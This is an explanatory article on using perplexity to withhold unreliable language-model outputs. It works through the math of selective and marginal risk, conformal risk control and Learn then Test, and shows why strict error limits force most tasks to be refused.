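# Perplexity as a filter for unreliable language-model outputs, and how much it refuses

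## What does it mean to withhold an output because its perplexity is high?

A perplexity filter decides whether to show a user what a language model has written. Perplexity is a number that summarises the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of its text as it produced them. It is low when nearly all of those probabilities are high, and it rises when the text contains pieces with low probability. The filter shows outputs with low perplexity and withholds the rest, on the assumption that outputs with high perplexity are more likely to contain errors.

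Developers want such filters because language models write fluent prose and plausible code whether or not the content is right. But a system that often refuses does little work. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a perplexity filter had to refuse over 80% of programming tasks to stay under a limit on errors, while a filter based on agreement between many sampled programs met the same limit by refusing 30%. Both figures come from one model on one set of Python problems, and their meaning depends on how the researchers defined refusals and errors.

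### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025), the probability of token $i$ is

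$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z$ stands for the logits, $x_{<i}$ for the text so far, and $T$ for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. With three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token gets a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. Any score built on these probabilities therefore depends on the temperature, and a cut-off that suits one setting will not suit another.

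The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Products of many small numbers quickly become unwieldy, so practitioners add logarithms instead. For an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, written in response to a prompt $x$, the sequence log-likelihood is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

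Dividing this sum by $L$ gives the average log-probability per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the model answers in five tokens with these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
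|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| opened | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| in | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 1932 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The probability of the whole answer is 0.081, and its sequence log-likelihood is −2.51. The average per token is −0.50, which makes the perplexity 1.65. This can be read as the number of equally likely options the model faced at a typical step. A perplexity of 1 means the model was completely certain of every token, and 2 corresponds to a coin toss at every token. If the model spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary at each step, perplexity would equal the vocabulary size (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025, *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*). It can be even higher when an output contains tokens to which the model gave less probability than a uniform guess would. The software behind *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements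 in model outputs, caps perplexity at ten billion to avoid numerical overflow.

Perplexity divides by length because each additional token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. A ten-token answer in which each probability from the table appeared twice would have a log-likelihood of −5.03, but its perplexity would still be 1.65. *MARS* (2024) lists this sensitivity to length among the key problems with using the raw probability of a sequence. However, the length-normalised value no longer corresponds to a true probability distribution over outputs. Researchers still use both versions, and *LProp* (2026) includes the averaged and the summed negative log-probability as separate baselines.

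Definitions of perplexity vary. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, which is strictly the logarithm of perplexity. Both quantities rank outputs in the same order, but a cut-off of 1.65 on perplexity corresponds to 0.50 on its logarithm. Some definitions also include the prompt's tokens. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) excludes them because differences between prompts would distort the comparison between answers. A filter on outputs should also exclude them, since an oddly worded question is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

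### The filter as a rule

Before deployment, a developer chooses a threshold $\tau$. For each task the system then generates an output, computes its perplexity and applies the rule:

$$\text{release } y \text{ if } \mathrm{PPL}(y) \le \tau, \text{ otherwise refuse}$$

The answer about the bridge reaches the user with a threshold of 2 but not with a threshold of 1.5. When the filter withholds an answer, the user sees "I don't know", or the system passes the question to a person or a stronger model. The filter never edits an output. A developer can set the threshold by hand or calibrate it on tasks with known answers so that errors stay under a stated limit.

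*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines the same kind of rule for image classifiers. It pairs a classifier with a selection function that outputs 1 for "answer" and 0 for "don't know". The score behind that function only has to rank predictions by confidence, so perplexity does not have to give the probability that an answer is correct. It would be a poor estimate of that probability. The model gave the correct answer "It opened in 1932." a probability of only 0.081, partly because it could have worded the same fact in many other ways. Fluent but wrong outputs can also get a high likelihood. For that reason, the monitoring system in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses log-probabilities as one kind of evidence about uncertainty, not as chances of success.

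A perplexity filter withholds an output based only on the model's confidence in it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists low confidence as one of three grounds for abstention. The other two are that the question may have no answer and that the exchange may conflict with human values. Refusal by a perplexity filter therefore has little to do with a chatbot declining a dangerous request.

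### Refusing one output or a whole task

When a filter rejects a single output, the system can generate another and try again. Refusing a task means giving up on the prompt altogether, because the model seems unlikely to solve it however often it tries. Zhou and colleagues studied this stronger decision. Their measure of a task's difficulty is H@k, the probability that $k$ randomly sampled programs are all wrong. If a model writes $n$ programs and $c$ of them pass trusted tests, the estimate is

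$$H@k = \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With ten programs and $k=3$, H@3 is 56/120, or 0.47, if two programs are correct, and 20/120, or 0.17, if four are correct. Under the default tolerance of 0.2 that Zhou and colleagues used, the model should refuse the task with two correct programs and accept the one with four, even though the other six programs for that task are wrong. An error rate over tasks is therefore not comparable with an error rate over single outputs.

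Trusted tests exist for the calibration tasks but usually not for users' tasks, so in deployment a score has to replace H@k. That score can be based on agreement between samples or on perplexity, and Zhou and colleagues tried both within the same calibration procedure.

Whether a model counts as able to do a task is partly a matter of convention. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, sampled five answers per question. They labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one answer was correct, but required three correct answers in multiple-choice science, where lucky guesses are more common. They then trained models to choose between solving a question and delegating it before writing any answer. A filter on output perplexity cannot act that early because it needs at least one finished output to score.

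### Counting refusals and errors

Imagine 100 tasks with one output each, of which 30 are wrong. The base error rate is 30%. Once a filter is in place, coverage is the share of tasks that the system answers, and the abstention rate is the share that it refuses. The errors that slip through can be set against either of two totals:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs released}}{\text{outputs released}} \qquad \text{marginal risk} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs released}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

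Marginal risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, so every refused task counts as a task without an error. If the system refuses half of the 100 tasks at random, it releases 50 outputs, of which about 15 are wrong. Marginal risk halves to 15%, but selective risk is still 30%, so a user who receives an answer has no more reason to trust it than before.

| Filter | Tasks refused | Wrong outputs released | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
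|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Random | 50 | 15 | 30% | 15% |
| Informative score | 50 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Perfect score | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call marginal risk "generalized risk" and explain when each measure is useful. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, which matters to a patient whose diagnosis the system has just accepted. Marginal risk is the share of all incoming cases in which an error passes unnoticed, which matters to the operator. An error tolerance α of 20% is ambiguous unless we know which of the two it limits. The "admission risk" of Zhou and colleagues is a marginal risk because it equals H@k for an accepted task and zero for a refused one. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal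 Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use "marginal" differently, for a guarantee that holds on average over the whole population rather than within each subgroup. The risk in their guarantee is the selective one.

All of these figures describe a filter at a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks outputs across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers have perplexities of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9, and two wrong answers have 1.5 and 2.4. The correct answer has the lower perplexity in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends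 to rank wrong answers ahead of right ones. AUROC does not account for the base error rate, as Traub and colleagues note in criticizing it. Two models with the same AUROC can therefore need very different numbers of refusals to meet the same limit.

### From the reject option to generated text

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is decades older than neural language models. Chow (1957) looked for the best design for character-reading systems after assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. In this tradition, the designer assigns weights to mistakes and refusals, then minimises the expected loss.

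It is often hard to put a number on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two alternatives, which are to set a ceiling on selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or to set a floor on coverage and seek the lowest risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, had given the field its current name and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage in theory. They observed that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything. They also proved that, for linear classifiers, any learner that guarantees zero errors must refuse every case under some distributions of data, even when a perfect classifier exists. High refusal rates under strict limits are therefore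 not unique to language models.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks and got better results. They scored each answer by the highest softmax probability among the labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their network classified about 93.5% correctly when it answered everything. When it refused a little over a fifth of the test images, its error on the rest stayed below 1%. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, they compared this score with one that runs the network many times with random parts switched off. When the network answered 60% of the images, the error was 10% with the simple score and more than 20% with the other, so the extra computation did not improve the ranking there.

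Generated text is harder to filter than a classifier's output, because a language model makes a long series of choices and can express a correct answer in many ways, while a classifier makes one choice from a fixed list. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) provided early baselines for detecting errors in whole sequences, using machine translation and speech recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used the term "selective generation" for releasing good outputs and abstaining on poor ones. It treated perplexity as the natural counterpart of the highest softmax probability in classification, since both derive from the softmax. In its tests on summarisation and translation, perplexity was a reasonable choice for inputs like those in the training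 data but unreliable for unfamiliar inputs.

Perplexity is the score to try first largely because it is convenient. The model computes the token probabilities as it writes, so the filter needs no additional samples and no second model. *OpenHalDet* lists it as a training-free method that requires only access to the token log-probabilities. The sampling-based baselines in *LProp* each need ten runs of the model, and the agreement scores of Zhou and colleagues need 64 programs and 64 generated tests for every problem. The formula for perplexity is also the same for an essay, a translation or a Java class. Kotti and colleagues trace it to work by Jelinek and others in 1977, and they suggest that a software team could review confident code more lightly than doubtful code. That is safe only if confident code is mostly correct. They measured how predictable the code in 1,008 GitHub files is to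 a model, and predictable code can still have bugs.

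## How is the refusal threshold set so that errors stay under a stated limit?

A developer who wants at most 5% errors could run the model on a calibration set, a collection of tasks with known correct answers, and pick the loosest perplexity threshold at which the observed error rate is 5%. But if the calibration set happens to contain few confident errors (wrong outputs with low perplexity), the chosen threshold will be too loose for later tasks. Searching many thresholds for the loosest one that looks acceptable makes this more likely. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test account for this risk when choosing the threshold, without changing the model or the score.

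### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, described a rule for any loss that never rises as the threshold tightens. In a refusal filter, a task's loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the marginal risk. If $\hat{L}(\tau)$ is the average over $n$ calibration tasks at threshold $\tau$, the developer picks the least strict threshold for which

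$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{L}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 100 calibration tasks and a limit of 5%, the left side is the number of released errors plus one, divided by 101. Four released errors give 5/101, or 4.95%, which is within the limit. Five give 5.94%, which is not. Suppose that 30 of the 100 outputs are wrong and that the developer considers four thresholds (the counts are invented):

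| Perplexity threshold | Outputs released | Wrong outputs released | (Wrong + 1) / 101 | Wrong share of released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22 | 1 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 1.3 | 38 | 4 | 4.95% | 10.5% |
| 1.4 | 47 | 6 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| 1.6 | 68 | 13 | 13.9% | 19.1% |

At the developer's threshold of 1.3, the system refuses 62 of the 100 tasks. About one in ten released answers is still wrong, because the 5% limit applies to marginal risk, which measures wrong released answers as a share of all tasks, including refused ones.

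The added one stands for the next task, whose outcome is unknown and which the rule counts as an error to be safe. Suppose the threshold can take any value, no two perplexities are equal, and the calibration set contains at least five errors. The loosest permitted threshold is then just below the perplexity of the fifth most confident error. A new task leads to a released error only if it is among the five most confident errors of all 101 tasks, including itself. If the new task comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the probability that it is among those five is 5/101. Formally, the tasks must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 101 is equally probable.

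*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this probability is an average over both the new task and the random draw of the calibration set. A particular calibration set can therefore still produce a threshold that is too loose. At the threshold where the true marginal risk is exactly 5%, a sample of 100 tasks has a 44% chance of containing four or fewer released errors, and in those cases the developer will choose a looser threshold. Larger samples reduce the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

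Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the rule to language models that answer "I don't know" and examined what it guarantees for a single calibration set. With a limit of 5%, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the true risk has at most a 10% chance of being 50% or more. They obtained a stronger guarantee by splitting the calibration data, choosing a threshold on each part and deploying the strictest. With 90% confidence, the risk then stays below about 2.7 times the limit, or 13.6% in this example.

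The rule also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold tightens. The loss behind marginal risk meets this condition because a stricter threshold can turn a released error into a refusal but cannot turn a refusal into a released error. Selective risk, however, can rise as the threshold tightens. If the output with the lowest perplexity is wrong and the next nine are right, releasing all ten gives a selective risk of 10%, but releasing only the first raises it to 100%.

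Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the rule can fail by an arbitrary amount when the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter. They restored the guarantee by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This helps only if the original loss falls almost steadily. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with making the same change to the average loss curve. The second method gives a lower curve but omits the correction for small samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) is more general. It splits the original proof into two steps, showing first that a steadily falling loss keeps the chosen threshold stable when one task is removed from the data, and then that this stability keeps the risk under control. Other losses can therefore qualify if something else makes the threshold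 stable.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already avoided the condition by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results. For each candidate, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk exceeds α. If $N$ calibration outputs pass the threshold and $W$ of them are wrong, the p-value for selective risk is

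$$p = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(N, \alpha) \le W\right]$$

This value, $p$, is the probability of $W$ or fewer errors if each released output were wrong with probability α. A small $p$ is evidence that the true risk is below the limit. With one candidate, the developer accepts the threshold if $p$ is at most δ, the tolerated chance of a false guarantee, often 10%. With many candidates, a bad threshold is more likely to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides δ by the number of candidates, so if δ is 10% and there are 20 candidates, each needs a $p$ of at most 0.5%. The developer can then deploy the least strict threshold that passed. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which uses the same test for reasoning models, issues no certificate if none passes. A system that has to respect the limit must then refuse everything.

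With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk at the deployed threshold is at most α. This is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as certifying the policy that the developer will actually use. It also notes that the test is equivalent to computing a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion, and requiring it to be at most α. Salem and colleagues' method also relies on a Clopper-Pearson bound, although they call it conformal risk control.

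Learn then Test can also limit marginal risk, but its stronger guarantee then makes it stricter than conformal risk control. With 100 calibration tasks, a 5% limit, 90% confidence and a single candidate threshold, it permits one released error, while conformal risk control permits four. With 20 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, it cannot accept a threshold even if that threshold releases no errors in the 100 tasks.

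Zhou and colleagues used Learn then Test to choose when a model should refuse a programming task. Their loss, H@k, can take any value between 0 and 1, and *Learn then Test* provides a different p-value for such losses, based on the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities. They state one guarantee for the average risk and another for each individual test task, but the procedure supports only the first. A system can accept a task that the model almost always fails, as long as enough other tasks keep the average below the limit.

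### How many calibration tasks are needed?

The easiest case to certify is one in which no released output is wrong. The p-value is then $(1-\alpha)^N$. For a selective risk of at most 5% with 90% confidence, $0.95^N$ has to be 0.10 or less, which takes 45 released outputs. If the developer tests 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, it has to be 0.005 or less, which takes 104. Any error raises the requirement:

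| Wrong outputs among those released | Released outputs needed, one threshold | Released outputs needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 104 |
| 1 | 77 | 146 |
| 2 | 105 | 182 |

These are counts of released outputs. A weaker score makes the filter refuse more tasks, so it needs more calibration tasks to reach the same counts. If only 7% of outputs pass the threshold, 45 releases take about 640 calibration tasks and 104 take about 1,490. HumanEval, one of the two sets of Python problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues, has 164 problems. At a release rate of 7% it would supply 11 or 12 outputs, too few to certify a selective risk of 5% even if all were correct.

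Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni penalty. The developer tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strict to loose, using the full δ each time and stopping at the first failure. Very strict thresholds release too few outputs to pass, so the sequence has to start at a looser one. In an ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that released fewer than 25 images. This method is especially vulnerable to confident errors. If the first threshold releases 45 outputs and one is wrong, the p-value is 0.33 and testing stops, even if a looser threshold would have passed. *Learn then Test* allows several starting points, but the developer must then divide δ among them.

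The number of outputs needed to certify an error limit also depends on the statistical test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, to explain why estimates of selective risk become unstable when a system answers few questions. The inequality does not account for rare errors varying less than common ones. In the form used in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), it would require 600 released outputs without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, while the exact binomial test would require 45.

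Kotte compared methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, while a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72 and a sequential test based on betting certified 80. Even the best method left almost nine in ten uncertified. On most of the datasets, the models' base error rates were far above the strict limits, and a sharper test cannot lower those rates.

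A guarantee that risk stays under a limit doesn't establish how often the system will answer. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) combines an upper bound on selective risk with a lower bound on the share of inputs accepted.

### Why a useless score still meets the limit

Both procedures work with any score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes risk control as independent of how well the model fits and how the data are distributed. The calibration step counts actual errors at each threshold, so if a poor score lets too many errors through at the looser thresholds, those thresholds fail and more outputs are refused.

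For marginal risk, there is a limit to this cost. The number of released errors can never exceed the number of released outputs, so

$$\text{marginal risk} \le \text{coverage} = 1 - \text{abstention rate}$$

A system that refuses a share 1 − α of all tasks has a coverage of α and a marginal risk of at most α, even if its score is a random number and every output is wrong. At the default tolerance of 0.2 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, a filter could therefore meet the limit by refusing 80% of tasks at random.

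Refusing tasks at random can keep marginal risk, the share of all tasks that get a wrong answer, under a limit α. If the base error rate is μ, the marginal risk is μ times the share of tasks answered, so the system can answer a share α/μ. For example, if 30% of outputs are wrong and the limit is 20%, refusing one task in three at random is enough. An abstention rate under a marginal limit is therefore evidence of a useful score only if it is clearly below the random rate, 1 − α/μ.

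Selective risk, by contrast, stays at μ under random refusal. Kotte notes that if μ is above α, the only valid policy for a random score is to refuse everything. Calibration will nearly always detect the problem, because with a base error rate of 30%, the chance that 45 randomly chosen outputs are all correct is about one in ten million. With a perfect score, a filter would still have to refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the tasks, or 26% when μ is 30% and α is 5%. How much a filter refuses between these extremes depends on the quality of its score.

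Salem and colleagues compared several scores for the small model Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, with a selective limit of 10%. The model answered 85% of the questions when the score was the negative log-probability of the chosen option, but only 5% when it came from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness. The average error rate was below the limit for both scores.

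However, the observed error rate exceeded 10% in about one trial in ten for both scores, although the procedure was supposed to allow this in only one in twenty. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. It probably also comes partly from choosing the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the number of thresholds, and from measuring risk on a limited number of test questions, which adds noise.

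### When deployment differs from calibration

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration tasks and the deployed tasks come from the same source. A developer who calibrates on short textbook exercises learns little about a filter's error rate on a company's old code. Even changing the prompt can break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold with a standard prompt and then applied it to a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning, the error rate among answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. With a more formally worded prompt, the error rate stayed within the limit, at 7.8%.

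In Kotte's tests on question answering and extracting names from text, thresholds did worse when moved to a different dataset. Those calibrated on one dataset broke a 10% selective limit on another in 14 of 16 cases. The new datasets had base error rates of at least 40%, so only heavy refusal could have met the limit. Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that rules calibrated on one dataset transferred well to another, though they concede that their assumption of independent tasks from one distribution may seem too strong. Both of their datasets contain short Python problems, so this is evidence about transfer between similar tasks.

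Conformal risk control can correct for some kinds of shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to give more weight to types of task that occur more often in deployment than in calibration, if the developer knows how much more often. For an arbitrary shift, they prove that the risk is at most α plus the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration task's distribution and the new task's. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. This bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With 100 calibration tasks, a distance of only 0.001 for each raises a 5% limit to 15%.

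Another option is to keep checking the risk after deployment. Kotte tested a monitor that is later given the correct answer to every task, including those it refused, and releases outputs only while it can certify that the risk is within the limit. It stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. But a deployed system usually receives feedback only on the outputs it releases. Kotte proves that, with only this feedback, no procedure can guarantee the selective limit under arbitrary shifts unless it refuses every task.

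The calibration labels also have to be reliable. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of them at random, coverage fell from 85% to under 9%, with no violations of the limit. Most of the model's answers were correct, so the flips mainly marked correct answers as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. In code generation, the more worrying mistake is labeling a wrong program as correct. MBPP, the second dataset of Zhou and colleagues, has three tests per problem, and a wrong program that passes all three counts as correct. Gaps in the tests make the threshold too loose, and no statistical correction can detect them.

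### Guarantees for subgroups

A limit on average risk allows a system to make many errors on one group of tasks if it makes few on others. The limit also becomes unreliable when the mix of groups changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With a single threshold, risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, risk did not exceed the limit in any trial for either model.

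Difficulty was first defined by the same score that the filter used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When difficulty was defined by another model's score instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Each additional group is another chance for a false certificate, so separate thresholds do not guarantee that every group stays within the limit at once. Salem and colleagues therefore arrange the groups in a hierarchy, from all tasks down to levels of difficulty within a subject, and divide δ among them. The system first applies the threshold of the most specific certified group, skipping any group that had too little data for a certificate. If the output fails that threshold, the system moves up to a broader group. The developer calibrates each broader group's threshold on the tasks that the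 narrower groups left unanswered, since these are harder than average.

On the science questions, this eliminated observed violations for Qwen and Llama and reduced them to 3% for a third model, Gemma-3-4B. But the models answered much less:

| Model | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% |

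Part of the loss comes from the extra confidence each group requires. For a selective limit of 10% with 95% confidence, a single group needs 29 released answers without an error. If five groups split the same δ equally, each needs 44. Salem and colleagues had too few examples to meet even the single-group requirement when they moved Llama to the science questions from a different benchmark with 25 labelled questions from the new set. They could not certify any threshold on those questions alone, so the model had to refuse everything. With 50 labelled questions, it answered 28% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70%.

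## Why can a modest error limit force the refusal of most tasks?

Small calibration sets reduce a filter's coverage somewhat, but a strict limit can force it to refuse a large share of outputs even when the developer knows every error rate exactly. Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are correct and 300 are wrong. A 5% limit on selective risk allows one wrong output for every 19 correct ones. If the filter accepts half of the correct outputs, or 350, it can accept at most 18 wrong ones. It must therefore reject at least 94% of the wrong outputs while rejecting only half of the correct ones.

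### The condition from Bayes' rule

Let $e$ be the base error rate, $T$ the share of correct outputs that pass the threshold and $F$ the share of wrong outputs that pass it. Bayes' rule gives the share of errors among the released outputs:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{eF}{eF + (1-e)T}$$

This is at most α exactly when

$$\frac{T}{F} \ge \frac{e}{1-e} \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The left side is a likelihood ratio, the rate at which correct outputs pass the filter divided by the rate at which wrong ones pass. On the right, the first factor is the odds that an output is wrong before filtering, and the second is the user's required odds that an output is correct after filtering. With a base error rate of 30% and a limit of 5%, the product is 0.43 × 19, or 8.14. A limit of 10% lowers it to 3.86. Refusing at random always gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

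The same rule applies to medical tests. Hughes (2020) explains in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* that the probability of disease after a positive result changes with the prevalence of the disease, even if the test identifies sick and healthy people at the same rates. Likewise, a filter that stays within its error limit for one model can exceed it for a weaker model, even if it ranks both models' outputs equally well.

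Looking at the refused outputs gives the abstention rate directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, express selective risk in terms of coverage, the base error rate and the share $p$ of refused answers that were wrong. For a filter that leaves the answers themselves unchanged, their formula can be rearranged to

$$\text{abstention rate} = \frac{e-\alpha}{p-\alpha}$$

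Refusals lower the error rate only if $p$, the share of refused outputs that are wrong, is above $e$, the error rate without refusals. In our example, the filter must refuse 26% of outputs if every refused output is wrong, 56% if half are wrong, and 83% if 35% are wrong.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions and got about 40% of them wrong. A filter based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, refused 27% of the questions. Only 44% of the refused answers were wrong, close to the 40% expected from refusing at random. The error rate among the remaining answers, calculated with the formula, was still about 38%. With a score based on agreement between ten sampled answers, 87% of the refused answers were wrong, and the error rate fell to 22%.

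### From the condition to an abstention rate

The condition applies to a single threshold. To find how many outputs a filter must refuse, we also need the score distributions of correct and wrong outputs. A simple model assumes both are normal with the same variance. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, call this perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve. The AUROC is the area under that curve.

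Let a higher score mean more trust, as with the negative logarithm of perplexity. Wrong outputs have a mean score of 0 and correct ones a mean of $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the filter releases outputs that score at least $c$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad T = 1-\Phi(c-d), \qquad F = 1-\Phi(c)$$

For an AUROC of 0.75, $d$ is 0.95, and the loosest threshold that satisfies the 5% limit is 2.28. About 9.3% of correct outputs and 1.1% of wrong ones pass this threshold, so the filter releases 6.9% of all outputs and refuses the other 93%.

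The next table repeats this calculation for other scores and limits, with a base error rate of 30%. Its values are illustrative and come from the model, not from an experiment.

| AUROC | Refused, 5% selective limit | Refused, 10% selective limit | Refused, 20% selective limit | Refused, 5% marginal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.65 | over 99.9% | 97% | 57% | 71% |
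| 0.75 | 93% | 73% | 29% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 44% | 17% | 47% |
| 0.95 | 37% | 26% | 13% | 31% |
| Perfect | 26% | 22% | 12.5% | 25% |

The choice of limit matters fairly little when the score is good. With an AUROC of 0.95, halving the selective limit from 10% to 5% lowers coverage from 74% to 63%. With an AUROC of 0.65, the same change lowers coverage from below 3% to about 0.03%, or three outputs in 10,000.

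Likelihood scores can be this weak in practice. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, scored the answers of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by their average negative log-probability. On TriviaQA, this score's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 and averaged 0.65. The models' base error rates were between 28% and 48%.

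A marginal limit forces fewer refusals because it requires only that $F$ be at most α/$e$, or one in six wrong outputs here, regardless of how many correct outputs pass. Zhou and colleagues used a marginal limit when they found that over 80% of outputs were refused, so the selective columns of the table do not explain their result.

Refusals also fall as the model makes fewer errors. The second table, again an illustration from the same model, keeps the selective limit at 5% and varies the base error rate:

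| | Base error rate 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required $T/F$ | 19 | 8.14 | 4.75 | 2.11 |
| Refused, AUROC 0.65 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 72% |
| Refused, AUROC 0.75 | 99% | 93% | 78% | 34% |
| Refused, AUROC 0.85 | 89% | 67% | 46% | 15% |
| Refused, AUROC 0.95 | 63% | 37% | 22% | 6% |
| Refused, perfect score | 47% | 26% | 16% | 5% |

A filter with an AUROC of 0.75 refuses nearly all outputs from a model that is wrong half the time, but only about a third from one that is wrong 10% of the time. Improving the model can therefore reduce refusals more than improving the filter. Starting from an AUROC of 0.75 and a base error rate of 30%, cutting the error rate to 10% lowers refusals to 34%, while raising the AUROC to 0.85 lowers them only to 67%.

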